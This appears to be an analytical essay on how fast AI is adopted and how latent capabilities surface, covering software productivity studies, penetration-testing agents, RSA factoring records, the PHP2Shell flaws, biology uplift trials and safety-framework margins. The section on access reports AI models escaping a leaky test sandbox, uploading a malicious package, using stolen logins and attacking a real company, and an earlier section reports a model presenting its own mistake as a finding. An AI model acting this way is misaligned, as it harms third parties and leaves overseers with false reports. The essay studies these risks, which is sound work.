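The Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only use "in producing goods or services". It now covers "any business function", which can include drafting emails, so older figures aren't comparable with newer ones. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By December, the share of all businesses using AI had reached 25.0%, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

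Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms, partly because most firms are tiny. Suppose one firm with 200 employees uses AI and nine firms with four employees each do not. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 85% of employees work for a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025 to 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Some workers also use AI on their own initiative in firms that haven't formally adopted it.

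The share of workers who count as AI users depends on how often someone has to use AI to be counted. Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work, and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports the latest results. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites another study in which Gallup took part. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and asked those with jobs about their use of AI.

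| Source | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg (Census Bureau figures) | The business used AI in the past two weeks | 25% of businesses |
| Kemp | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% of employees |
| Lazer and colleagues | For work, at least once a month | 45% of workers |
| Chalfant | At least once a week | 28% of employees |
| Kemp | At work, every day | 16% of employees |

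AI at work has passed the halfway mark that defines common use, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, if every worker is a potential user and using it a few times a year counts as use. If only daily use counts, it is about a third of the way to that mark.

Use is also narrow. In the working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers mainly used it for writing, analysing documents and finding information. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. Those workers may have found uses that others could copy, or they may have jobs that suit AI. Averages like these are also of little help in judging danger, since a harmful use needs only a few capable users.

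People report productivity gains from AI more often than they report profits. McKinsey, a consulting firm, collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, the same as a year earlier. Even a tiny contribution counts, so this share could stay flat while gains grew at the firms that reported them.

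The eight-in-ten figure may also be too optimistic. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, but afterwards believed the tools had made them faster.

### Faster than the personal computer

The best-known comparison with earlier technologies is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). It found that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and the internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

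AI's wait is still shorter if we count from an earlier date. Hobbyists could buy ready-made computers in 1977, and programmers could use GPT-3 in 2020, which makes the waits seven years for computers and four for AI. But a computer cost thousands of dollars in today's money, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Trying it once a month is also a much smaller commitment than putting a computer on every desk. Bick and colleagues estimated that people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

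Businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. By December 2026, use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Adoption therefore seems to be speeding up, at least relative to firms' own forecasts.

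### Tasks models could do and tasks people give them

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by work task, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues found that people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in about 4%.

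Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compares data on how Claude is used with earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could in theory do in half the time. By those ratings, a model could do 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations that quickly, while actual use of Claude covered 33%.

The other 61 points are not a reliable measure of latent capability. The ratings are judgements from 2023, and nobody checked them by having a model do the work. Many depend on extra software around the model, and where nobody has built that software, the delay is due to missing tools. Other tasks are ones that people do with a rival's model, or could already hand to Claude but haven't thought to. Still, the comparison suggests that even programmers, who took up AI early, use it for far less than they could.

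### A company that set out to double its output

Programmers' work leaves detailed records, so researchers can follow what happens after programmers adopt AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

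A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The more cautious of the study's two main models estimates the total gain from AI at 46% by April 2026. The rest of the doubling was a company-wide rise, which could include effects of AI that this method can't detect.

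The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The tools were not randomly assigned, and the models improved during the same months, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better models.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. Similarly, new cotton mills gained from electricity sooner than old ones. But the newer code also used more modern languages, which may explain some of the difference.

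Experience mattered less than expected in the company that He and colleagues studied, where the gain was similar at most levels of seniority. By contrast, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which only the experienced ones became more productive.

Reviewing became the difficult part. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the company grew, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss faults that take a year to cause trouble.

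### From code to released software

A pull request is several steps from a product that someone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

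They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. These are the combined effects of adopting all three:

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
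| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The two studies agree more closely than their headlines suggest, since pull requests roughly doubled in both. If the company's releases followed the same pattern, its doubled pull requests would have led to a much smaller increase in finished software.

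Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by a bottleneck that moves down the line. When code was slow to write, writing held up everything else. Now the code arrives quickly and waits for people to review it, combine it with other work and decide to release it. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If, for illustration, the two inputs have equal weight, output is

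$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the work arriving from the previous stage and $H$ is human effort at the next one. Both start at 1. Doubling $X$ alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited $X$ raises it by only 26%. Further gains require more human effort or a tool that replaces some of it, as the AI reviewers did in the company.

Another bottleneck may come after release. The number of new applications grew in three of four online marketplaces after mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't grow in any of the four. Either the additional applications are poor or users take time to find them, and the data can't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that firms write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

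### Early losses and the productivity J-curve

Reorganising work costs money before it brings any in. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how this affects productivity statistics. Accountants record an investment when a firm builds a machine for its own use, but when its employees spend a year redesigning jobs and retraining, they record the wages as a cost and no output. Measured productivity therefore dips and later rises, in the shape of a J.

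Take a hypothetical firm in which 100 people make 100 units a year:

| Year | People producing | People reorganising | Units produced | Units per person employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

In year 1 the firm seems to have become 10% less productive, though ten people were building something of value. In year 3 the figures overstate its productivity, because part of the extra output is a return on work that nobody recorded as an investment.

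Some evidence for such a dip comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that adopting AI lowered both productivity and profitability in the short run. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from giving up structured ways of managing production. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, provided they survived. But if failed adopters drop out of the data, the later part of the curve looks better than what a typical adopter can expect.

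These factories used AI that predated ChatGPT, often built into production equipment, so the size of their losses can't be used to predict those of an office that buys a chatbot. The software company shows no sign of a drop in output, but its spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

McKinsey's flat profit figure is what one would expect near the bottom of a J-curve, but also what one would expect if AI does little for profits and never will. So the J-curve is a useful explanation only if it includes a date by which the gains should appear.

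### Whether institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. They treat the invention of better methods, the development of products and adoption as separate stages. Adoption requires people and organisations to change how they work, and faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed it up. A hospital has to test a new tool, train its staff, settle who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy regulators. Where errors can cause serious harm, as with self-driving cars, developers also have to learn from real use in small, cautious steps. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. They also doubt that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer once hours of use and the cost of access are taken into account.

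One reply is that AI needs far less new equipment than electric power did. The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to findings by the research group Epoch AI reported in Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*.

The other reply is that AI can help install itself. A model can connect itself to a company's databases, rewrite old software and draft the training material, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The software company offers some support for this, because AI took over much of the reviewing there within months when human reviewers fell behind.

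Even with unlimited tools, a public target and a willing technical staff, that company took ten months to double an intermediate measure of output, and its older code had hardly benefited by then. Most organisations have less money, more old systems and more rules, so Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that reorganisation will hold AI back in hospitals, courts and government offices. But a timescale of decades looks too long for software firms.

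### Whether tests overstate what models can do

Both sides of that argument assume that the models could do the work if organisations let them. Epoch AI tested this assumption on its own work, which includes planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In October 2026 it gave 11 such tasks to six models and graded their output by the standards it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026).

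*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that takes judgement. In a small experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human employee would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment.

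In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

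Fable and Astra differed by 17 points in real work but are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This is good evidence that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much of a job a model can take over. It is weaker evidence about the models' limits, because a better scaffold might have prompted Astra to check its token limit. The sample is also only a handful of tasks from one organisation.

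The models in the November trial also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to let them check each other's research. The software company let AI check code, but in code a failed test reveals many errors. If people have to find and correct the mistakes in a report that meets 82% of the requirements, it may save them a few hours or no time at all.

People can start using a model for a task almost as soon as it is good enough. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. At least for this task, they had needed a better model, and they changed their habits soon after getting one.

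## Security cases: when an unused ability becomes dangerous

A technology raises national output only after many people adopt it, which is partly why the benefits of factory motors took about 40 years to show up in the statistics. Some kinds of harm need far fewer people and can begin as soon as one capable and willing group has a working method. A group that learns how to break into widely used software, for example, can do damage that week, even if nobody else learns how for a decade.

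### The first group and the typical group

Suppose 200 groups are looking for a way to draw out a model's latent capability for breaking into computers. Each finds it at a rate of 5% a year, whatever the others do. With $N$ groups and a rate of $\lambda$ each, the chance that at least one has the method by time $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-N\lambda t}$$

and the expected wait for the first is $1/(N\lambda)$. Since 200 × 0.05 = 10, that is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The expected share of groups with the method is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which reaches half after $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about 14 years. With 2,000 groups, the first would find the method in less than four days, but it would still take 14 years to reach half of them.

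These figures depend on several assumptions: that the groups are independent and equally skilled, that their rate of discovery is constant, and that all of them are willing to do harm. Changing the last three gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Expected wait for the first group | Wait until half have the method |
|---|---|---|
| 200 equal groups, 5% a year each | 5 weeks | 14 years |
| 10 skilled groups at 50% a year, 190 others at 2.6% | 5 weeks | 24 years |
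| 10 groups at 5% a year, 190 that can never find it | 2 years | Never |
| 200 equal groups, starting at 0.1% a year and doubling every year | 1.8 years | 9 years |
| 200 equal groups at 5% a year, of which 4 are willing to do harm | 5 years for the first willing group | 14 years |

The time until the first group has the method depends only on the sum of all the groups' rates. Unequal skill therefore makes no difference if the sum stays the same, but it matters a great deal if most groups have no chance. The rate will probably rise while models and scaffolds keep improving, which matters most for the typical group. At a constant 0.1% a year, half of the groups would have the method after almost 700 years. If the rate doubled every year, they would have it after nine years.

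The least realistic assumption is that the groups succeed independently, because they read the same papers and use the same models. If the method requires a model that comes out in two years, all 200 groups must wait for it, and many may then succeed at about the same time. If the first group publishes its method, the others can copy it within days. The estimate of 14 years is therefore much less reliable than the estimate for the first group. Copying also makes the last row of the table less reassuring, since the four willing groups can use what the other 196 discover.

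This calculation doesn't apply to every harm. One capable intruder can steal a company's records, but defrauding millions of people takes either many criminals or a tool that makes the fraud easy to repeat.

### A scaffold that outperformed nine of ten professionals

*Import AI 438* treats the ARTEMIS experiment on a university network, described earlier, as a sign of a capability overhang in computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that ARTEMIS placed second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were valid, which implies that two of its eleven reports were false alarms. Codex and another existing scaffold did worse than most of the professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

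The agents raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with programs that require a graphical interface. False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because the owner of a network has to check every report, while an intruder can try several and needs only one to be real.

The test was easier than a real intrusion in some ways. The university had agreed to it, and every participant received an account with a student's permissions, as Clark notes. A criminal would have to get an account first and then avoid attention. The test also covered only one network. But the result is good evidence against assuming equal skill, because the team that built the better scaffold got far more out of AI than users of existing scaffolds.

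### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA, a widely used method of encryption, relies on a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who can work out the primes can break the encryption. Researchers track progress in factoring with a public list of challenge numbers that don't protect anything. In 2020 a French and American team factored one with 250 digits, or 829 bits. According to SciTechDaily, the computation took the equivalent of one powerful processor core running for 2,700 years, and was spread over tens of thousands of machines.

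That record stood for six and a half years, until Eric Lu factored a 260-digit number on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a larger, 896-bit number on 19 September. According to the PostQuantum.com account cited earlier, both had AI agents adapt existing software to run on graphics chips in idle machines, so the obstacle had mostly been a lack of specialised programming.

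If records fell at random, once every six and a half years on average, the chance of another falling within 16 days would be less than 1%. The two results were almost certainly connected, either because both men had recently gained access to capable agents or because Lu's success encouraged Weis.

Factoring a challenge number harms nobody, and modern websites generally use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are far harder to break. However, Weis said that 1,024-bit keys, which some old equipment may still use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips. Few groups own such fleets, so cost still limits who could break these keys. Public records show only when someone announced a result, and a group that broke a real key would probably keep quiet, so someone may be able to break keys earlier than any record shows.

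### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes, or *patches*, for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). They had been in the language for more than a decade.

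| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | PHP's maintainers learn of one of the flaws |
| Earlier in 2026 | The security team Calif uses AI to help build working *exploits*, programs that take advantage of the flaws |
| 17 October | First known attempts to attack servers |
| 21 October | The maintainers release patches |
| 22 October | Attempts reach the millions, with no confirmed break-in |
| Late October | Attacks succeed against decoy servers |

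Part of the delay between 2024 and 2026 arose because the maintainers in effect took the lack of a known exploit as evidence that none was possible. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had seen several bugs in 2024, but the bugs remained unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. The rest of the delay was organisational. Constantin (2026) describes in *A structural failure* how the Foundation's work on one flaw stalled for months, and EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) cites a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus. The two causes are related, since it is easy to put off repairing a flaw that seems harmless.

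*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, before the flaws were patched. Whittaker suggests that highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they stole the details, their head start came from Calif's discovery.

Many attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell after the patches came out. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts within about a day, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Criminals who control networks of hijacked devices joined in the day after (Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). Yet Sanabria, a security specialist who followed the case, found in late October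 that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. Calif and another skilled team, Trail of Bits, reportedly had working exploits and kept them private. Almost all of the attackers had little chance of success, much like the 190 groups in the table that could never find the method.

By late October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers, which researchers leave open to observe attackers, but there were no reports of mass break-ins (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The headline on Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, conflicts with these accounts by describing the exploit as ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted.

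That is hard to answer, because the preparations may have prevented the damage. The largest web hosts received the patches before the public did, which protected a large share of websites. But many other servers were still unpatched at the end of October, and there were no reports of mass break-ins among those either. The difficulty of the exploit therefore probably protected people at least as much as the early patches did. That protection could disappear as soon as someone publishes a working version.

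Defenders had less time to respond to other flaws reported in 2026. In July, Searchlight Cyber announced a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Working demonstrations circulated within hours of the patch, and serious attacks began in less than two days. The Regional Security Operations Center's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* gives an even shorter interval in its title. A patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

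Attackers probably found the flaw in cPanel, which companies use to manage web servers, before any friendly researcher did. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) dates the first attacks to 23 February and the patch to 28 April, while the researcher who reported the flaw seems to have done so only in mid-April. Defenders who waited for the first public report would have acted far too late.

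### When access is the missing piece

In the cases so far, people lacked a method or the skill to use one. A capability can also be harmless because the model has no connection to anything it could damage. Developers rely on this when they test whether models can break into computers. They put the model in an isolated network and ask it to retrieve hidden information from another machine.

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Nobody had improved the models or given them a new method of attack. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

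In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public site from which people install software, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

Anthropic's first investigation, in July, found three of these incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet (Anthropic). The incidents involved six runs in total, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that made 20,000 such runs would have a 57% chance of at least one break-in. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company, so they were not independent. But the first-group calculation also applies to a single organisation that runs a model many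 times, because an event that is very rare in any one run becomes likely over a year of testing.

The incidents also complicate the assumption about willingness, because no one at Anthropic or its testing partner intended harm. The models pursued their task recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. One internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the runs that Anthropic repeated from the same situation. A capable AI agent with an open connection and a badly chosen task may therefore cause harm even without a malicious user.

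In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). In all of these tests, the models ran without the security filters that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Ordinary users therefore still face filters that the testers had removed, but someone running a comparable open-weight model could remove them too.

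### Proofs and patches

Defenders can use the same capabilities to find flaws before attackers do. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries (collections of code that many programs share) with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic reports confirmed flaws privately to the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix the code before it publishes details (Anthropic, 2026).

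But maintainers still have to deal with the flaws that are found. Barron (2026) writes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the popularity of AI tools brought PHP's maintainers an influx of reports and proposed changes, which take a lot of time to review. The software company met the same bottleneck when AI doubled its output of code. PHP had no large staff to absorb the extra work, and Whittaker notes that the number of maintainers stayed about the same as bug reports increased.

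A more ambitious approach is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Testing can't do this, because there are too many possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion of them, and checking them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. In *formal verification*, someone writes a mathematical proof that covers all the inputs, and a computer checks each step. This used to be far too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

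In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are narrower than the one for seL4, an operating system core, which took 20 person-years. Some show, for example, that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Comparing the two projects directly would therefore exaggerate the gain in speed, though verification clearly takes much less work than it did.

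A proof also covers only the property that someone thought to state, and it assumes that the software underneath works. *Who watches the watchers* describes a search for bugs in a formally verified version of zlib, a common data compression library. The search found a memory error in the supporting software that the verified program needed to run.

The slowest step is often getting the repaired software onto people's machines. Suppose a million servers have a flaw and each month their owners patch half of the servers that are still vulnerable. After six months, more than 15,000 are still open to attack. An attacker needs only one of them, so defenders have to patch them all. Defence against a software flaw, like the broad benefits of a new technology, therefore depends on how quickly the typical owner acts. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and Sanabria points out that the language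 is also used in old home routers and office equipment, which people seldom update.

Suppose that 10 of the 200 groups are attackers and 190 are researchers who report what they find. An attacker will be the first to find a given flaw only 5% of the time. But if owners take three months to install a patch after a researcher's discovery, the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is patched rises to 16%. If patching takes a year, the chance is 42%. Beyond a certain point, adding more researchers does less good than shortening the time to patch.

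Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but says attackers could have the advantage during the transition. This seems right for software with active maintainers and a few large hosts, who can patch millions of sites at once. Defenders may never catch up on equipment that nobody updates.

### Novices in the biology laboratory

The main fear about AI and biology is that a model could let untrained people do work that used to require specialists. Two trials published in 2026 compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Their results differ sharply, apparently because one trial had novices answer questions on a computer and the other had them do laboratory work.

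*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology questions and problems that they could solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they did better than experts on most of the tests that had an expert score. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

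*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical laboratory work with or without AI. Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and its success rate on a typical task, estimated by combining the results, was 1.4 times that of the other group. But the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, so the trial is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

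Together, the trials suggest that lack of hands-on skill was still a serious barrier in 2025, even for people with good written advice. But so few people completed the full set of tasks that the laboratory trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also used models that are now more than a year old, and average results for novices are weak evidence of how much AI could help the most able or persistent of them.

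Hands-on skill is also harder to pass on than software. Anyone who gets a copy of a working exploit can run it, but someone who is told how to do a laboratory technique still has to practise it. The time between the first capable user and the hundredth should therefore be longer in biology than in computer security, unless laboratory equipment takes over more of the manual work.

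## Forecasts and safety rules that allow for later improvements

Before a company releases a model, its testers have a few weeks to find out what the model can do. Users then have months or years to find better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods for the same weights. A forecast based only on the testers' results will usually be too low, and a safety rule based only on those results will be too lenient.

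### Counting later gains as extra training

Forecasters can put training and later improvements on one scale, called *effective computation*:

$$E = C \times A \times G$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, $A$ is the efficiency of the training methods relative to those of a reference year, and $G$ is the compute-equivalent gain from everything people add after training. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and methods three times as efficient as the reference, the model's effective computation on release day is 6 × 10²⁵. If better tools later multiply this by 5, it rises to 3 × 10²⁶. Many forecasters leave out $G$ because it is hard to measure.

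In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected larger computers and better algorithms to raise effective computation about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. Aschenbrenner separately expected further gains from "unhobbling", which meant removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. The chatbots of the time, for example, had to answer almost at once, couldn't operate a computer, and knew nothing about the user's job. Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 models would work on a problem for millions of tokens instead of hundreds, and that companies could use them much like remote employees.

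The forecast about tokens has come true, since the UK AI Security Institute now gives models budgets of tens of millions of tokens in some tests. The forecast about remote employees has another year to come true, but no model met the standard for employees on any task in Epoch AI's November 2026 trial.

Much of the progress since GPT-4 came from work done after pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text before any post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many tests began to rise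 almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Not all of those abilities were necessarily present in GPT-4. No prompt could have turned it into a current reasoning model, and large-scale reinforcement learning may create abilities as well as reveal them. OpenAI may also have used better pre-training methods to make models cheaper rather than better at prediction. Since GPT-5.3, pre-training has improved quickly again. Aschenbrenner was right to expect large gains from later stages of development, but "unhobbling" is a misleading name for the gains that required a lot of new training.

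Forecasters can also publish one forecast for ordinary tools and another for the best ones. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared how well six forecasting methods would have predicted the performance of existing models. For their main forecasts, they used a model's release date to predict its rating in blind comparisons by users, then used that rating to predict its test scores. The low forecast assumed a scaffold that nobody had optimised and no extra computation for each answer (Apollo Research).

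"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 would be 54% with ordinary tools and 87% with the best tools. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who planned around the lower forecast would have underestimated that score by about 27 percentage points.

### A margin for improvements between tests

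Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance how test results will affect their decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a company using such a framework names capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, the company might compare how novices perform with and without the model, as the biology trials did.

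The result applies to the tools the novices had that day. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective computation of $D$, the next test is a year away, and the company expects better tools to be worth a factor of 5 by then. It should approve the model only if

$$5E < D$$

If the threshold $D$ is 10²⁷, the model has to test below 2 × 10²⁶. A model that tests at 4 × 10²⁶ is a factor of 2.5 below $D$, but if tools improve steadily, it will cross $D$ after about seven months.

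The margin changes with the circumstances:

| Situation, with tools improving fivefold a year | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Next test in a year | 5 |
| Next test in three months | 1.5 |
| Next test in a year, and today's test misses a factor of 2 | 10 |
| Next test in a year, and the company also wants to cover an unlikely gain of 20 | 20 |
| No way to withdraw the model, which stays useful to attackers for three years | 125 |

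These figures depend on strong assumptions. The calculation assumes that models become dangerous at a particular point on a single scale, and nobody knows where that point is. It also assumes that tools improve dangerous abilities as much as other abilities. Larger token budgets helped far more with difficult expert questions than with medical advice, so an average gain could be far too high or too low for a particular danger. Progress may come in jumps, as it did with step-by-step prompting. A short interval between tests helps only if the company can restrict the model as soon as it fails one. For harms that need only a few capable people, the relevant gain is the one the most skilled group achieves.

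A company could avoid some of these problems by measuring the dangerous ability directly, for example by the length of the security tasks a model can do. But it would still need to give the model ample resources during the test. Suppose the company sets its limit at tasks that take a person four hours and requires a fivefold margin, so a model passes if it can't reliably do tasks of 48 minutes or longer. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one recent model could do tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and about four hours when it had 50 million. If the company had tested with the smaller budget, it would have approved a model that was already at the limit.

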